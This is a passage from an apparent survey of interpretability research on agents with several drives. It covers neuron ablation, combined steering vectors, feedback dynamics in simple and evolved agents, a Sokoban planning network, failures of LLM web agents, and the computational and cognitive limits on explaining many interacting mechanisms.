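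The 12-point average loss combines falls of 22 to 30 points on six tasks with rises of about 25 points on the two where the model should have preferred an answer to a refusal. Seventeen of the 25 tasks offer two responses, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Those tasks give 34 average results across the two kinds of specialist, and in 33 of them ablation moved accuracy closer to 50 per cent, whether it started above or below. The same would happen if the model had one strong preference and ablation weakened it. The scores also clustered closer to zero after ablation, which fits this explanation. The selected neurons do matter, because ablating them had a larger effect than ablating random ones, but the results can be explained without a second drive that these neurons inhibit.

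Selecting neurons by their activation also leaves it uncertain whether they are the important ones, because a neuron can be highly active on every kind of text, and a usually quiet neuron can be decisive when it fires. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried selecting the neurons that had changed most from the original model, but found those less influential. The effects of ablation differed greatly between models. It lowered the largest SmolLM2 harmlessness model's score on harmlessness tasks by 24 points but did not lower GPT-2 large's. Setting neurons to zero can also put a network into states it never normally enters. Replacing them with their average values would in principle disrupt the network less, but the results then varied so much that the researchers kept using zero.

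About half of the neurons selected for the two objectives were the same. Random draws from the same layers overlapped by 30 per cent, which is high because the selected neurons were concentrated in the late layers. This comparison controls for layer, but not for the fact that both specialists began as copies of one language model. A neuron that was already highly active in that model could easily be selected for both objectives even if it had nothing to do with either. A better comparison would include the original model's most active neurons.

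In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating neurons that appear on only one list lowered it by about 1 point or less. Some of that gap may come from the sizes of the groups. The paper defines the overlap as the shared neurons divided by all those on either list, so an overlap of 50 per cent means that two-thirds of each list is shared. The shared group would then be twice as large as either of the others. But the paper also reports that the shared neurons make up under 5 per cent of the network, which implies a smaller overlap, so the true sizes are unclear.

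Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the two objectives used the shared neurons in compatible or conflicting ways. They copied the activations of these neurons from a helpfulness model into a mixed one, then did the same from a harmlessness model. They scored each pair of patches +1 if both changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. If every patch had some effect, −0.5 means that three in four pairs changed accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.039, which is close to an even split.

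The evidence for a conflict inside the shared neurons comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret it as two incompatible representations in the same neurons. The evidence could equally reflect one representation, a scale from refusing to answering, which the two kinds of training set at opposite ends. To test this, researchers could look inside the shared neurons of a mixed model for one direction that tracks danger and another that tracks usefulness. If the two directions were exact opposites, there would be only one scale. If not, it should be possible to change the model's position along one direction while holding the other fixed.

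### Adding steering vectors

Steering experiments work with directions, so they needn't find a separate set of neurons for each drive. To steer towards several behaviours at once, researchers can add a weighted sum of vectors to the model's state h:

new h = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where each v is a steering vector and each α sets its strength. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, adding one unit of each gives a push of length 1.41. With a cosine of 0.6 the length is 1.79, so strengths that suit each vector alone can be too much together.

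*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to combine steering vectors, which had mixed results. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) merged several vectors into one and found that the behaviours mostly interfered with one another. Cao and colleagues (2024) had partial success with two vectors at a single layer. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined two instructions by putting each vector into a different layer, but only in a small test on one model.

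Kang and colleagues suspected that badly chosen layers and strengths explained the failures. In one test, they steered four Llama and Qwen models to answer English questions briefly and in another language. They built the language vector from texts in English and the target language, and the conciseness vector from prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers and failed almost completely at the latest. Conciseness steering generally worked best at the second. In the smaller Llama model, for example, they chose layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness.

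With these settings, one forward pass could produce answers that were both short and in the right language. Kang and colleagues conclude that sums of vectors work if each vector has a suitable layer and strength. The results for language and conciseness only partly support this. The combined score, which drops sharply if an answer is in the wrong language, too long or irrelevant, was generally lower than when the models were told what to do, and it varied more between languages. One example listed as a success, a reply about vaccination, is in broken German. Part of the shortfall may come from measuring length in tokens, since some languages need more tokens to express the same thing.

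Kang and colleagues also suggest that vectors combine better when they are closer to perpendicular. The cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was near zero at most depths and slightly positive in the late layers. This fits the suggestion, but the researchers call their support for it preliminary. The cosine is also only a rough guide when the vectors are added at different layers. By the time the state reaches layer 14, the model has processed the language vector through eight layers, most of which are not simple sums, so adding the vectors doesn't guarantee that their effects add.

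### Learning how to combine

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) replaces plain addition with trained input tokens. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained an artificial token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French or using 50 to 70 words, to make the model respond as it would to the written instruction. They then trained one more token, placed between two behaviour tokens, to mean "do both". They left four behaviours out of this last step to test whether the joining token worked on new combinations.

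The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied both requirements in a pair, in per cent:

| Method | Pairs used in training | Pairs with a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 |
| Behaviour tokens with the trained joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 |

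Kang and colleagues gave credit for any shortening, while Radevski and colleagues required an exact range of words or sentences, so the latter's poor result for activation steering doesn't contradict the former's findings. The steered outputs were also mostly broken text, so the vectors did more damage than we would expect from a conflict between two behaviours alone.

The order of the tokens mattered, and it mattered more as their number grew, so the joining token did not combine the behaviours as a sum, which would be the same in any order. In a test of four behaviours on a larger model, accuracy was 53.5 per cent with the tokens alone and 64.4 per cent with written instructions. The best and worst orders of the same four tokens differed by 60 points on average.

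The joining token may not be the model's own way of combining instructions, because the training searched for any input that would produce the right outputs. Nothing in the training favoured an input that the model would meet, or an internal state that it would enter, when someone simply asks for a short answer in French. The token's position is also some evidence that it isn't the model's own method, since it lies near no word in the model's vocabulary, whereas the token for French lies near the word "French". But as Radevski and colleagues say, this is expected, because the training started the joining token at zero and kept it away from the behaviour tokens.

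All steering experiments share this limitation. When a steering vector changes behaviour, we learn that later layers respond to that direction, but not whether the model uses it when the behaviour arises without steering, or whether it reaches the same strength. When two vectors interfere with each other, the cause may be that they were added too strongly, and the drives may not interfere without steering. The emotion vector results don't settle whether a state adds its own influence on behaviour or modulates another drive. Successfully summing two vectors doesn't settle this either, because the experimenter added them.

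A more direct test would leave the model unsteered and give it four versions of each question: as it stands, with a request for German, with a request for brevity, and with both. Researchers could record the state h in each case and apply the interaction formula to the states themselves:

h(both) − h(German) − h(brief) + h(neither).

If the result is close to zero at some layer, the effects of the two requests add there without intervention. If it isn't, the remaining vector points to what the model does differently when it is given both. Ablating that direction would show whether the difference affects the answer.

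## Feedback between drives, behaviour and environment over time

Most of the experiments so far were about why an agent produced one output at one moment. But an agent that keeps acting changes its own needs and later inputs, so each action helps cause the next. Even a very small agent can show how this makes behaviour harder to explain.

The agent has two needs, hunger and thirst. At each step it reduces the larger one by 2, and the other rises by 1. Neither can fall below 0. From hunger 5 and thirst 4 it eats, which leaves hunger at 3 and thirst at 5. So it drinks, which leaves hunger at 4 and thirst at 3. It then eats again and continues to alternate at every step.

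The agent ate the second time because it was hungrier than it was thirsty, having just drunk. It had drunk because it was thirstier than it was hungry, having just eaten. These explanations are true, but each explains only one act by the act before it. The whole loop explains why the agent alternates. Let D be hunger minus thirst. The agent eats when D is positive and drinks when D is negative. Eating lowers D by 3 and drinking raises it by 3, so D runs 1, −2, 1, −2, changing sign after every act.

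An animal that walked to the water after every bite would spend its day walking. Suppose, then, that the agent carries on with what it is doing until the other need leads by at least 3. The table compares the two versions, giving hunger first and thirst second:

| Step | Needs, no margin | Act | Needs, margin of 3 | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 4 | eat | 5, 4 | eat |
| 1 | 3, 5 | drink | 3, 5 | eat |
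| 2 | 4, 3 | eat | 1, 6 | drink |
| 3 | 2, 4 | drink | 2, 4 | drink |
| 4 | 3, 2 | eat | 3, 2 | drink |
| 5 | 1, 3 | drink | 4, 0 | eat |
| 6 | 2, 1 | eat | 2, 1 | eat |
| 7 | 0, 2 | drink | 0, 2 | eat |
| 8 | 1, 0 | eat | 0, 3 | drink |

The second agent eats and drinks in bouts. At step 1, with hunger 3 and thirst 5, it eats because it was already eating. If it had reached the same needs by drinking, for instance from hunger 2 and thirst 7, it would have kept drinking. So to explain its action, we need to know both its current needs and what it was already doing.

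### State space, attractors and hysteresis

The *state* of a system is whatever we must know about it now to work out what it will do next, and its *state space* is the set of all its possible states. The first agent's state is two numbers, hunger and thirst, so its state space is a flat chart with one axis for each. The second agent's state space is two copies of that chart, one for when it is eating and one for when it is drinking, and the agent switches between them when the lead reaches 3.

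The second agent eventually settles into a cycle of six steps. It eats at (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), then drinks at (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and starts again. It reaches this cycle from any whole-number starting levels. The cycle is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points. An attractor makes much of an agent's history irrelevant. Someone could correctly trace the causes of today's third bite back to hunger 5 and thirst 4, but almost any other starting levels would have led to the same bite.

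Some of the history still matters, though. *Hysteresis* is the dependence of a system's behaviour on how it reached its present conditions. For example, a thermostat set to switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21 may be on or off at 20. Once our agent has settled, it eats on half of its visits to (1, 1) and drinks on the other half, so a researcher who recorded only the needs might conclude that it chose at random. The agent's path on the chart crosses itself at that point. A system without randomness always leaves a given state the same way, so a crossing means that either chance is involved or the chart is missing a variable.

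Feedback also makes the effect of an intervention depend on how we measure it. Suppose we intervene once, at (1, 1), to make the agent drink instead of eat. It returns to the cycle three steps out of phase, so from then on it eats whenever an undisturbed copy would be drinking. The intervention changes what the agent does at every later step, but not how often it eats.

### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

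Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, applied these ideas to an agent whose workings he had not designed. The agent moves left and right while an object falls towards it. Seven distance sensors feed five interneurons, which affect one another and drive two motor neurons. An evolutionary search set the connection strengths, favouring networks that made the agent finish under circles and far from diamonds. The best network scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

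The agent first centres the object in its view, then moves back and forth beneath it, and finally either settles under it or moves off. Tests with other shapes showed that the agent responds mainly to the object's width.

To find out when the agent decides, Beer replaced circles with diamonds, and diamonds with circles, at different moments of the fall. The agent's sensitivity to the swap came and went several times until late in the fall. If the agent had decided at a single moment, swaps before it would have changed the outcome and swaps after it would not. For circles, the agent was mostly committed to a catch when it reversed direction and uncommitted between reversals. A chain of causes therefore can't include "it recognises a circle" as a step, because there is no single moment at which that step occurs.

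Beer explained the loop in two steps. First, for each position of the falling object, he calculated the sideways speed that the network would eventually settle at if the object stopped there. Each of these settled states is an attractor, and some positions have more than one. He then included the object's motion. Because the object keeps moving, the network is always approaching a settled state that has already shifted, a lag he called "neuronal inertia".

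The agent scans because the lag carries it past the middle and the network's response to the new view then turns it round. It catches a circle when the lag ends while the agent is in a central region where the settled speed is zero. With a wider object, the regions that push the agent away are larger and the agent enters them earlier, so it normally leaves before it can come to rest.

The agent's internal state still determines the outcome in some cases. Beer compared four trials in which the object entered the central region. If the object had stayed there, the network would have brought the agent to a stop in all four. Instead, the agent stopped for one circle and one diamond and moved away from the other two objects, because the network's activity differed when the object entered. Two of these outcomes were mistakes, and the sensor readings at the time wouldn't explain them.

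Beer also used his account to make testable predictions. He had noticed that the agent caught some shapes that were nearly diamonds. By his analysis, objects of that width came to the centre of the agent's view one scan early, in time for the central region to trap the agent. The same reasoning implied two more such mistakes for objects wider than any diamond the agent had met during its evolution, and both appeared at roughly the widths he calculated. He also correctly predicted that disabling one connection between two interneurons, just as a circle entered the central region, would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle.

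The timing of an ablation therefore matters as much as its target. When Beer removed another interneuron for whole trials, diamond avoidance fell only from 99.4 to 99.2 per cent, but circle catching fell from 95.1 to 88.8 per cent. That neuron is almost always silent and matters at one point in the behaviour, but averaging over the whole trial makes it look like a minor contributor to everything.

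This analysis covers only one network, and Beer acknowledged that nobody had yet checked whether other agents evolved for the same task work the same way.

### Two carts as each other's surroundings

The hunger and thirst chart left out a variable inside the agent, but a missing variable can also be in the agent's surroundings. An *open dynamical system* is one that something outside it keeps influencing, and researchers who use the idea distinguish the agent by itself from the total system of agent and surroundings. The agent's path through its states can cross itself, because the same internal state can occur in different surroundings and lead to different next states. The state of the total system includes the surroundings, so its path cannot cross itself if nothing random is involved.

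*The Open Dynamics of Braitenberg Vehicles* (Hotton and Yoshimi, 2024) applies this approach to pairs of Braitenberg's carts. Each cart is part of the other's surroundings, so when one turns, it changes what the other senses and how the other turns, which then changes what the first one senses. The pair can wander, wind around each other or follow one another. Dawson's student encountered this feedback with her two-robot convoy.

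Hotton and Yoshimi's analysis covers *relative equilibria*, motions in which the carts keep the same position relative to each other while the pair as a whole moves, for example by revolving. Because the arrangement stays fixed, we can explain the motion by asking what holds the arrangement steady. In UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024), Yoshimi says the full mathematical treatment is 250 pages long, even though the wiring of both carts was known.

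### Does a dynamical model explain or only describe?

Wag your two index fingers in opposite phase, like windscreen wipers, and slowly speed up. At some point they slip into moving inwards and outwards together. Slow down again and they stay that way. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses the standard model of this effect, a single equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

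Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, and b/a falls as they move faster. When b/a is above 0.25, there are two attractors, one at φ = 0 (both fingers move inwards and outwards together) and one at φ = 180 degrees (the wiper pattern). Below 0.25 only the first remains, so fingers that began in the wiper pattern must switch to it. When they slow down and the second attractor reappears, nothing pushes them back to it, which is another example of hysteresis.

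The equation predicts the switch, but φ and b/a are features of the movement it is supposed to explain, and neither refers to a nerve or a muscle. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that such a model describes a phenomenon without explaining it. On their view, a model explains when its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, or to what those parts do, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Craver had given a reason in 2006, in a passage Zednik quotes at length. He argued that we can use a summary of a phenomenon to work out some of what would happen if things were different, but it doesn't show why the pattern holds, so we can't use it to predict when the pattern would break down.

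Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein took the other side in 2008 and welcomed a growing minority of cognitive scientists who had given up mechanical explanation for dynamical systems theory. Chemero and others have answered the charge that the finger equation is merely descriptive by pointing out that it covers unobserved cases. It predicts, for instance, that fingers knocked out of rhythm will return to one of the stable patterns, and roughly how quickly. Variants of the equation also fit animal gaits, speech and the coordinated movements of two people. These systems share no single set of parts, which is some reason to look for an explanation of their resemblance in the dynamics.

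D falls by 3 while the agent with two needs eats and rises by 3 while it drinks. The agent changes activity when the other need leads by at least 3. Two different mechanisms would produce these dynamics. In one, the agent stores its current activity and compares the needs with a margin. In the other, it stores nothing and always serves the stronger signal, but the taste of food adds 2.5 to the hunger signal and the taste of water adds 2.5 to the thirst signal. If the needs are whole numbers, the two agents behave identically at every step. If we block taste, the first agent continues in bouts, while the second alternates between eating and drinking at every step.

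On this evidence Kaplan and Craver are right about faithfulness, because the rule alone cannot predict what happens when someone changes the parts. But the rule better explains why the agent acts in bouts at all, which a list of parts can't explain unless it shows how the signals change over time. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen combine the two demands by defining a mechanism by its parts, their operations and their organisation, and including the way these change over time in what produces the phenomenon. Researchers should therefore find the parts first and then use equations to work out what the organised whole will do.

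Zednik argues that Beer's study already fits this pattern, with a mechanism that extends across the network, the body and the falling object. Beer traced the settled speeds back to particular interneurons and tested one of the connections, so the equations do refer to parts. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the study, Clark praised the work as a concrete example of the understanding that dynamical modellers can realistically hope for.

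That success doesn't automatically carry over to models of people. In *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a notebook last updated in 2026, a writer trained in nonlinear dynamics is suspicious of attempts to explain human decision-making with eight variables and no noise. The objection doesn't apply to Beer's model because his equations define the agent, whereas a similar model of a person would rest on a guess about which few variables are enough.

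### A network that builds a plan in its own loop

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that learned the game from reward alone. The network is *recurrent*, meaning that it feeds its own earlier activations back into itself. Its three layers run three times before each move, and the results carry over to the next move. The network therefore has an internal feedback loop as well as the usual one through the game, in which each move changes the network's next input.

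Each layer keeps 32 grids of activations, called channels, laid out like the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them hold the plan. High activation on a square in one of these *path channels* means, for example, that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover the next few moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

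The network builds the plan in stages:

1. Connections from the image of the board activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other connections, the *plan extension kernels*, lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels spread it back along a path that has run into trouble, which erases the path and leaves room for another.
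4. Where two short-term directions compete for the same square, each inhibits the other until only the stronger remains.

In the last stage, attractors compete. In a level with two equally good routes, both start with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one suppresses the other within a couple of moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

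The researchers also erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous moment, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. This lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movement made the network switch to a move the researchers had chosen in 88 per cent of cases.

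Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually takes the shorter of two routes because plans grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first and be chosen. By interfering with this process, they got the network to choose the longer route. They found no record in the path channels that long routes are worse, even though the training reward subtracts a little for every move. This explanation would be hard to reach without following the network through time. An observer who said the network dislikes long routes would predict its ordinary choices correctly but be wrong about where the preference comes from.

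The explanation also works on a board larger than the 10 by 10 boards the network trained on. When the researchers strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level because its longer plans no longer faded. They also found the main elements in four more networks trained from different random starts.

The account is partial, since 21 channels have no label and the channels outside the plan also affect performance. It is still about as close as anyone has come to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's combination in a trained network of this complexity. Sokoban made the analysis much easier because the whole board is visible, each channel lines up with it square by square, and the plan is present in the network's activations before the agent acts on it. Most language-model agents have none of these features.

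### Explaining a whole trajectory

A language model becomes an *agent* when software lets it act, shows it the results and prompts it for another action. Its *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of inputs, actions and outcomes. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (2026), divide agents' failures into two kinds. A surface-level failure, such as a badly formed command, appears and originates in a single output. In a trajectory-level failure, every output may look reasonable while the agent follows a plan that went wrong some steps earlier. The simulated mailbox runs in which the model never resolved the conflict somewhat resembled trajectory-level failures.

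Some researchers argue that current methods rest on assumptions that agents violate. Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one controlled way, but after a single different action an agent may be on a different web page with a different history. If an agent makes a wrong decision at one step and carries it out competently over the next five, a researcher who examines the final step will be studying the wrong one. The same internal computation can also succeed on one website and fail on another, so examining the model alone cannot explain the difference.

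In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) take their evidence from a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they ran on live websites with a list of the available actions for each page. They report that 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Asked to find a particular car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

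Some methods predicted and controlled invented actions well. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, predicted from the end of the prompt whether the next action would be invented. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it would rank an invented action as more suspect than a valid one in 80 per cent of random pairs. Steering along the direction of a similar probe, placed slightly later, corrected up to 85 per cent of invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of valid ones. At those rates, 1,000 actions would include about 96 invented ones instead of 326.

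Attempts to locate the mechanism did much worse. The best adjustment to selected attention heads and neuron layers corrected 8.9 per cent of invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it corrected 29 and spoiled 16. Strengthening single layers produced invalid actions, but some were strings of nonsense, unlike the plausible search boxes that the model invents by itself.

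An agent's actions can change how much a mechanism matters to its later choices, even if the mechanism itself stays the same. In about half of the valid steps tested by Aghzal and colleagues, the agent had already used the same page element. When they corrupted the list of actions in those steps, the choice usually stayed the same, because the agent could copy the element from its record of past actions. When the list was the only source, corrupting it changed the choice. Either source was enough when both were present, as in the OR arrangement, but the agent had created the second source by acting. The same test on the same model can therefore show that the list is essential early in a trajectory and dispensable later.

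Building a fair comparison was also difficult. The researchers took valid steps and deleted the chosen action from the list. The agent invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases and otherwise found another valid one. Either way, the next page was usually so different that the two runs could no longer be compared.

These results are good evidence that the mistake is spread over many components and begins before the model starts to answer. They are weaker evidence that it builds up across steps. The early probe was applied after the model had processed the current page, so the signal could have arisen entirely within that step. A probe trained at the end of the previous step, before the model had seen the page, would be a better test. Some controlled comparisons are still possible despite divergence. Researchers could save one page, keep the task fixed and change only the recorded history.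 If the next action changed, this would show that the model's behaviour depends on its history, like that of an agent that goes on eating because it was already eating.

Aghzal and colleagues propose a longer programme. They want test collections that specify an environment and the true cause of each failure, and ways to approximate "what if" comparisons after two runs diverge. They also want methods that use correlation to find groups of suspect components, then test them by intervention. They propose training sparse autoencoders on agents' trajectories, because one trained on ordinary text found no features that explained the invented actions. Finally, they want tools that follow a plan across steps to find when the agent commits to it. These proposals mostly describe what is missing. The closest precedent for tracking plans is the work on Sokoban, where researchers could watch a plan form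 because they knew where it was stored.

Aghzal and colleagues also argue that testing an agent's behaviour isn't enough, because tests may miss rare failures that an internal monitor could catch. The main risk is that such a monitor may become unreliable when the prompt changes. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of the original JSON, a structured data format, their probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The task hadn't changed, so the probe had evidently learned something about the format as well as the mistake. Anyone using it as a monitor would need to check it again after every change to the prompt.

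## How the difficulty grows with the number of mechanisms

Adding mechanisms to an agent makes it harder to explain in four ways: researchers have more combinations to test, a complete description of the agent takes longer to analyse, more explanations fit the same results, and people lose track of the variables. These difficulties don't always increase together. Ten drives whose effects add up are not much harder to explain than two, but two simple rules that must agree can be very hard to analyse.

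### Measuring every combination

A set of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 possible effects and interactions, one for each non-empty subset. For ten components that makes 1,023: 10 single effects, 45 pairwise interactions, 120 three-way interactions and 848 of higher order. Calculating them all with the interaction formula takes one run for every combination of components, including the one with everything switched off. If each run takes a second, the time grows like this:

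| Components | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would only allow researchers to add about ten more components.

Random error also grows with the number of components in an interaction. A pairwise interaction combines 4 measurements, a five-way interaction 32 and a ten-way interaction 1,024. If each measurement has an independent error of typical size e, the error in a k-way interaction is e·√(2ᵏ), which is 2e for a pair, 5.7e for five components and 32e for ten. Estimating a five-way interaction as precisely as a pairwise one therefore takes eight times as many repetitions of each combination.

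Assumptions can remove the need for most of these runs. If the effects of ten components are additive, 11 runs are enough, one with everything off and one with each component on alone. If there are also pairwise interactions but nothing of higher order, 56 runs are enough, and even 30 components need only 466. But those runs can't show whether higher-order interactions are absent, because none of them has three components on at once. A sensible check is to add some runs with many components on and see whether the pairwise model predicts the results.

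### Computing an explanation from a full description

With a complete wiring diagram, a computer could simulate any combination of mechanisms without experiments on the agent. But turning the diagram into an explanation can take too long to be feasible.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied this problem for *ensembles*, groups of models that vote on an answer. Some of their ensembles consisted of decision trees, which ask a series of questions about the input until they reach an answer. Others consisted of linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. For each kind, the researchers worked out how hard it is to answer five questions about a decision:

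| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest change that could reverse it? | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | harder | easy | harder |
| How often do these inputs lead to the same decision? | easy | hard | hard | hard |
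| What is each input's Shapley value? | easy | hard | hard | hard |

A problem is "easy" if a program can always solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" if no program can do so, assuming widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

Two models that are easy to analyse separately can be hard to analyse together. For example, an agent has five switches, worth 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21. One rule permits action if the switches that are on total at least 17, and another permits it if they total at most 17. Each rule is trivial to analyse alone, since turning everything on satisfies the first and turning everything off satisfies the second. But if the agent acts only when both rules permit it, it can act if and only if some of the five numbers add up to exactly 17.

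None of the 32 combinations do. We can check them all with five switches, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers. Computer scientists call this the *subset-sum problem*. Bassan and colleagues used it to prove that the first two questions in the table become hard with only two linear models. Their proof that the third question reaches a higher level of difficulty uses five.

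The result for two models depends on large weights, though. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the switches one by one and keep a manageable list of the totals they can produce. Two drives with coarse weights therefore needn't be hard to analyse, even if they must agree before the agent acts.

For trees, by contrast, Bassan and colleagues found that four of the five questions are easy when the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding the smallest guarantee, which is hard even for one tree. An ensemble of k trees with m possible endpoints each has at most mᵏ ways to choose one endpoint from every tree. Three trees with 100 endpoints each give up to a million combinations, and ten give up to 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones, because shrinking the individual models doesn't remove the difficulty that comes from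 combining them.

For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found no such gap between explaining one model and explaining many. A program can quickly rewrite a group of voting networks as a single larger network, so explaining one network is already as hard, in this sense, as explaining a group.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied similar questions about finding circuits inside multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks of layered neurons that also form part of transformers. Many of the problems they studied were computationally hard. An easier one was finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works but contains at least one component whose removal would stop it from working.

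A researcher can find a circuit that produces the behaviour, and identify one component it needs, by putting the network's components in any order and removing them from the front. The full network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component must stop the behaviour. Testing the halfway point, and then halving the remaining range each time, finds such a point among 1,000 components in about ten tests. The circuit just before that point works, but it may still include hundreds of components that do nothing, and a different order of removal could lead to a different circuit.

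The hardness results in both papers are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast and correct for every possible model, but they don't show that the networks people train are hard to analyse. The results showing that a problem is easy are stronger in practice, because they hold for every model of the stated kind. Neither kind of result is about human understanding. A program might find a guarantee involving 80 inputs in a fraction of a second, but the guarantee wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

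### Several explanations for one network

More components also allow more rival explanations. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to a signal, and a motor runs when the signal reaches 5. Any five parts are just enough to run the motor, so there are 252 minimal circuits. A researcher who finds one of them and tests it by removing the other five parts will see that the motor still runs, even though the circuit omits half of the parts that normally contribute.

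Explanations can also agree about which parts matter but disagree about what those parts compute. For example, Braitenberg's Vehicle 3c adds its signals from light, heat and oxygen at the motors (we can ignore organic matter here). One explanation might be that the vehicle first combines light and heat into a "comfort" score and then adds oxygen. Another might be that it first combines heat and oxygen into an "air quality" score and then adds light.

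We can test the comfort explanation by patching the light and heat signals from a second run into the first. The cart then turns at a rate equal to the second run's comfort score plus the first run's oxygen signal, as the explanation predicts. The air quality explanation also passes when we patch heat and oxygen instead. Both explanations pass for every pair of runs, but both are wrong because the cart adds all three signals at once.

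Looking for the subtotal among the cart's signals with a linear probe wouldn't show whether the cart computes it either, because the probe could calculate light plus heat from the separate signals. With ten signals, there are 1,012 possible subtotals of two to nine signals, and every one would pass both tests.

We can see that no wire in the cart carries a comfort score. In a trained network, a value may be spread over many neurons, so failing to find it in any single neuron is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. Several algorithms can match the same network perfectly in patching tests, and one algorithm can match several different sets of directions inside the network.

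Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations make the same predictions for every relevant input and intervention, either will do for predicting and controlling the agent. But a researcher who wants to know how the network really works needs further evidence. For example, they might look for a bottleneck that passes only the total of light and heat to later parts of the network. If those parts can still respond to the two signals separately, that point is not such a bottleneck.

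### How many variables a person can follow

People can struggle to understand an interaction even after someone has measured it correctly. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can process a relationship among about four variables at most.

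The difficulty rises quickly because each new variable changes the effects of the earlier ones. For example, a robot might turn more when a lamp is on, and the lamp might have a larger effect when the battery is low, which is a two-way interaction. If a low battery increases the lamp's effect more in the cold, the interaction is three-way. If this influence of the cold is stronger on rough ground, it is four-way. To check the four-way interaction on a bar graph, a reader has to compare 16 bars, and a fifth variable would make it 32.

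*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a similar task that used graphs about buying cakes. The 86 students began with simple preferences, such as fresh cakes over frozen ones, and then had to work out how other factors changed these preferences. They had to consider all the variables to answer correctly.

According to UQ News (2005), participants in Halford's study also became less confident as the interactions grew more complex. Halford attributed the limit to working memory, which temporarily holds the ideas a person is using. People can analyse larger interactions with notes, equations or a computer than they can in their heads.

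The limit applies to variables that have to be considered together, so it barely constrains the total number of mechanisms. A person can go through ten additive drives one at a time. But if ten components had all 1,023 possible effects and interactions, 638 of them would involve five or more components, so most of the explanation would be at or beyond the level where Halford's participants were guessing.

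Researchers who trace circuits in language models deal with this limit by leaving things out. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a chain from Dallas to Texas and then, combined with the request for a capital, to Austin. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

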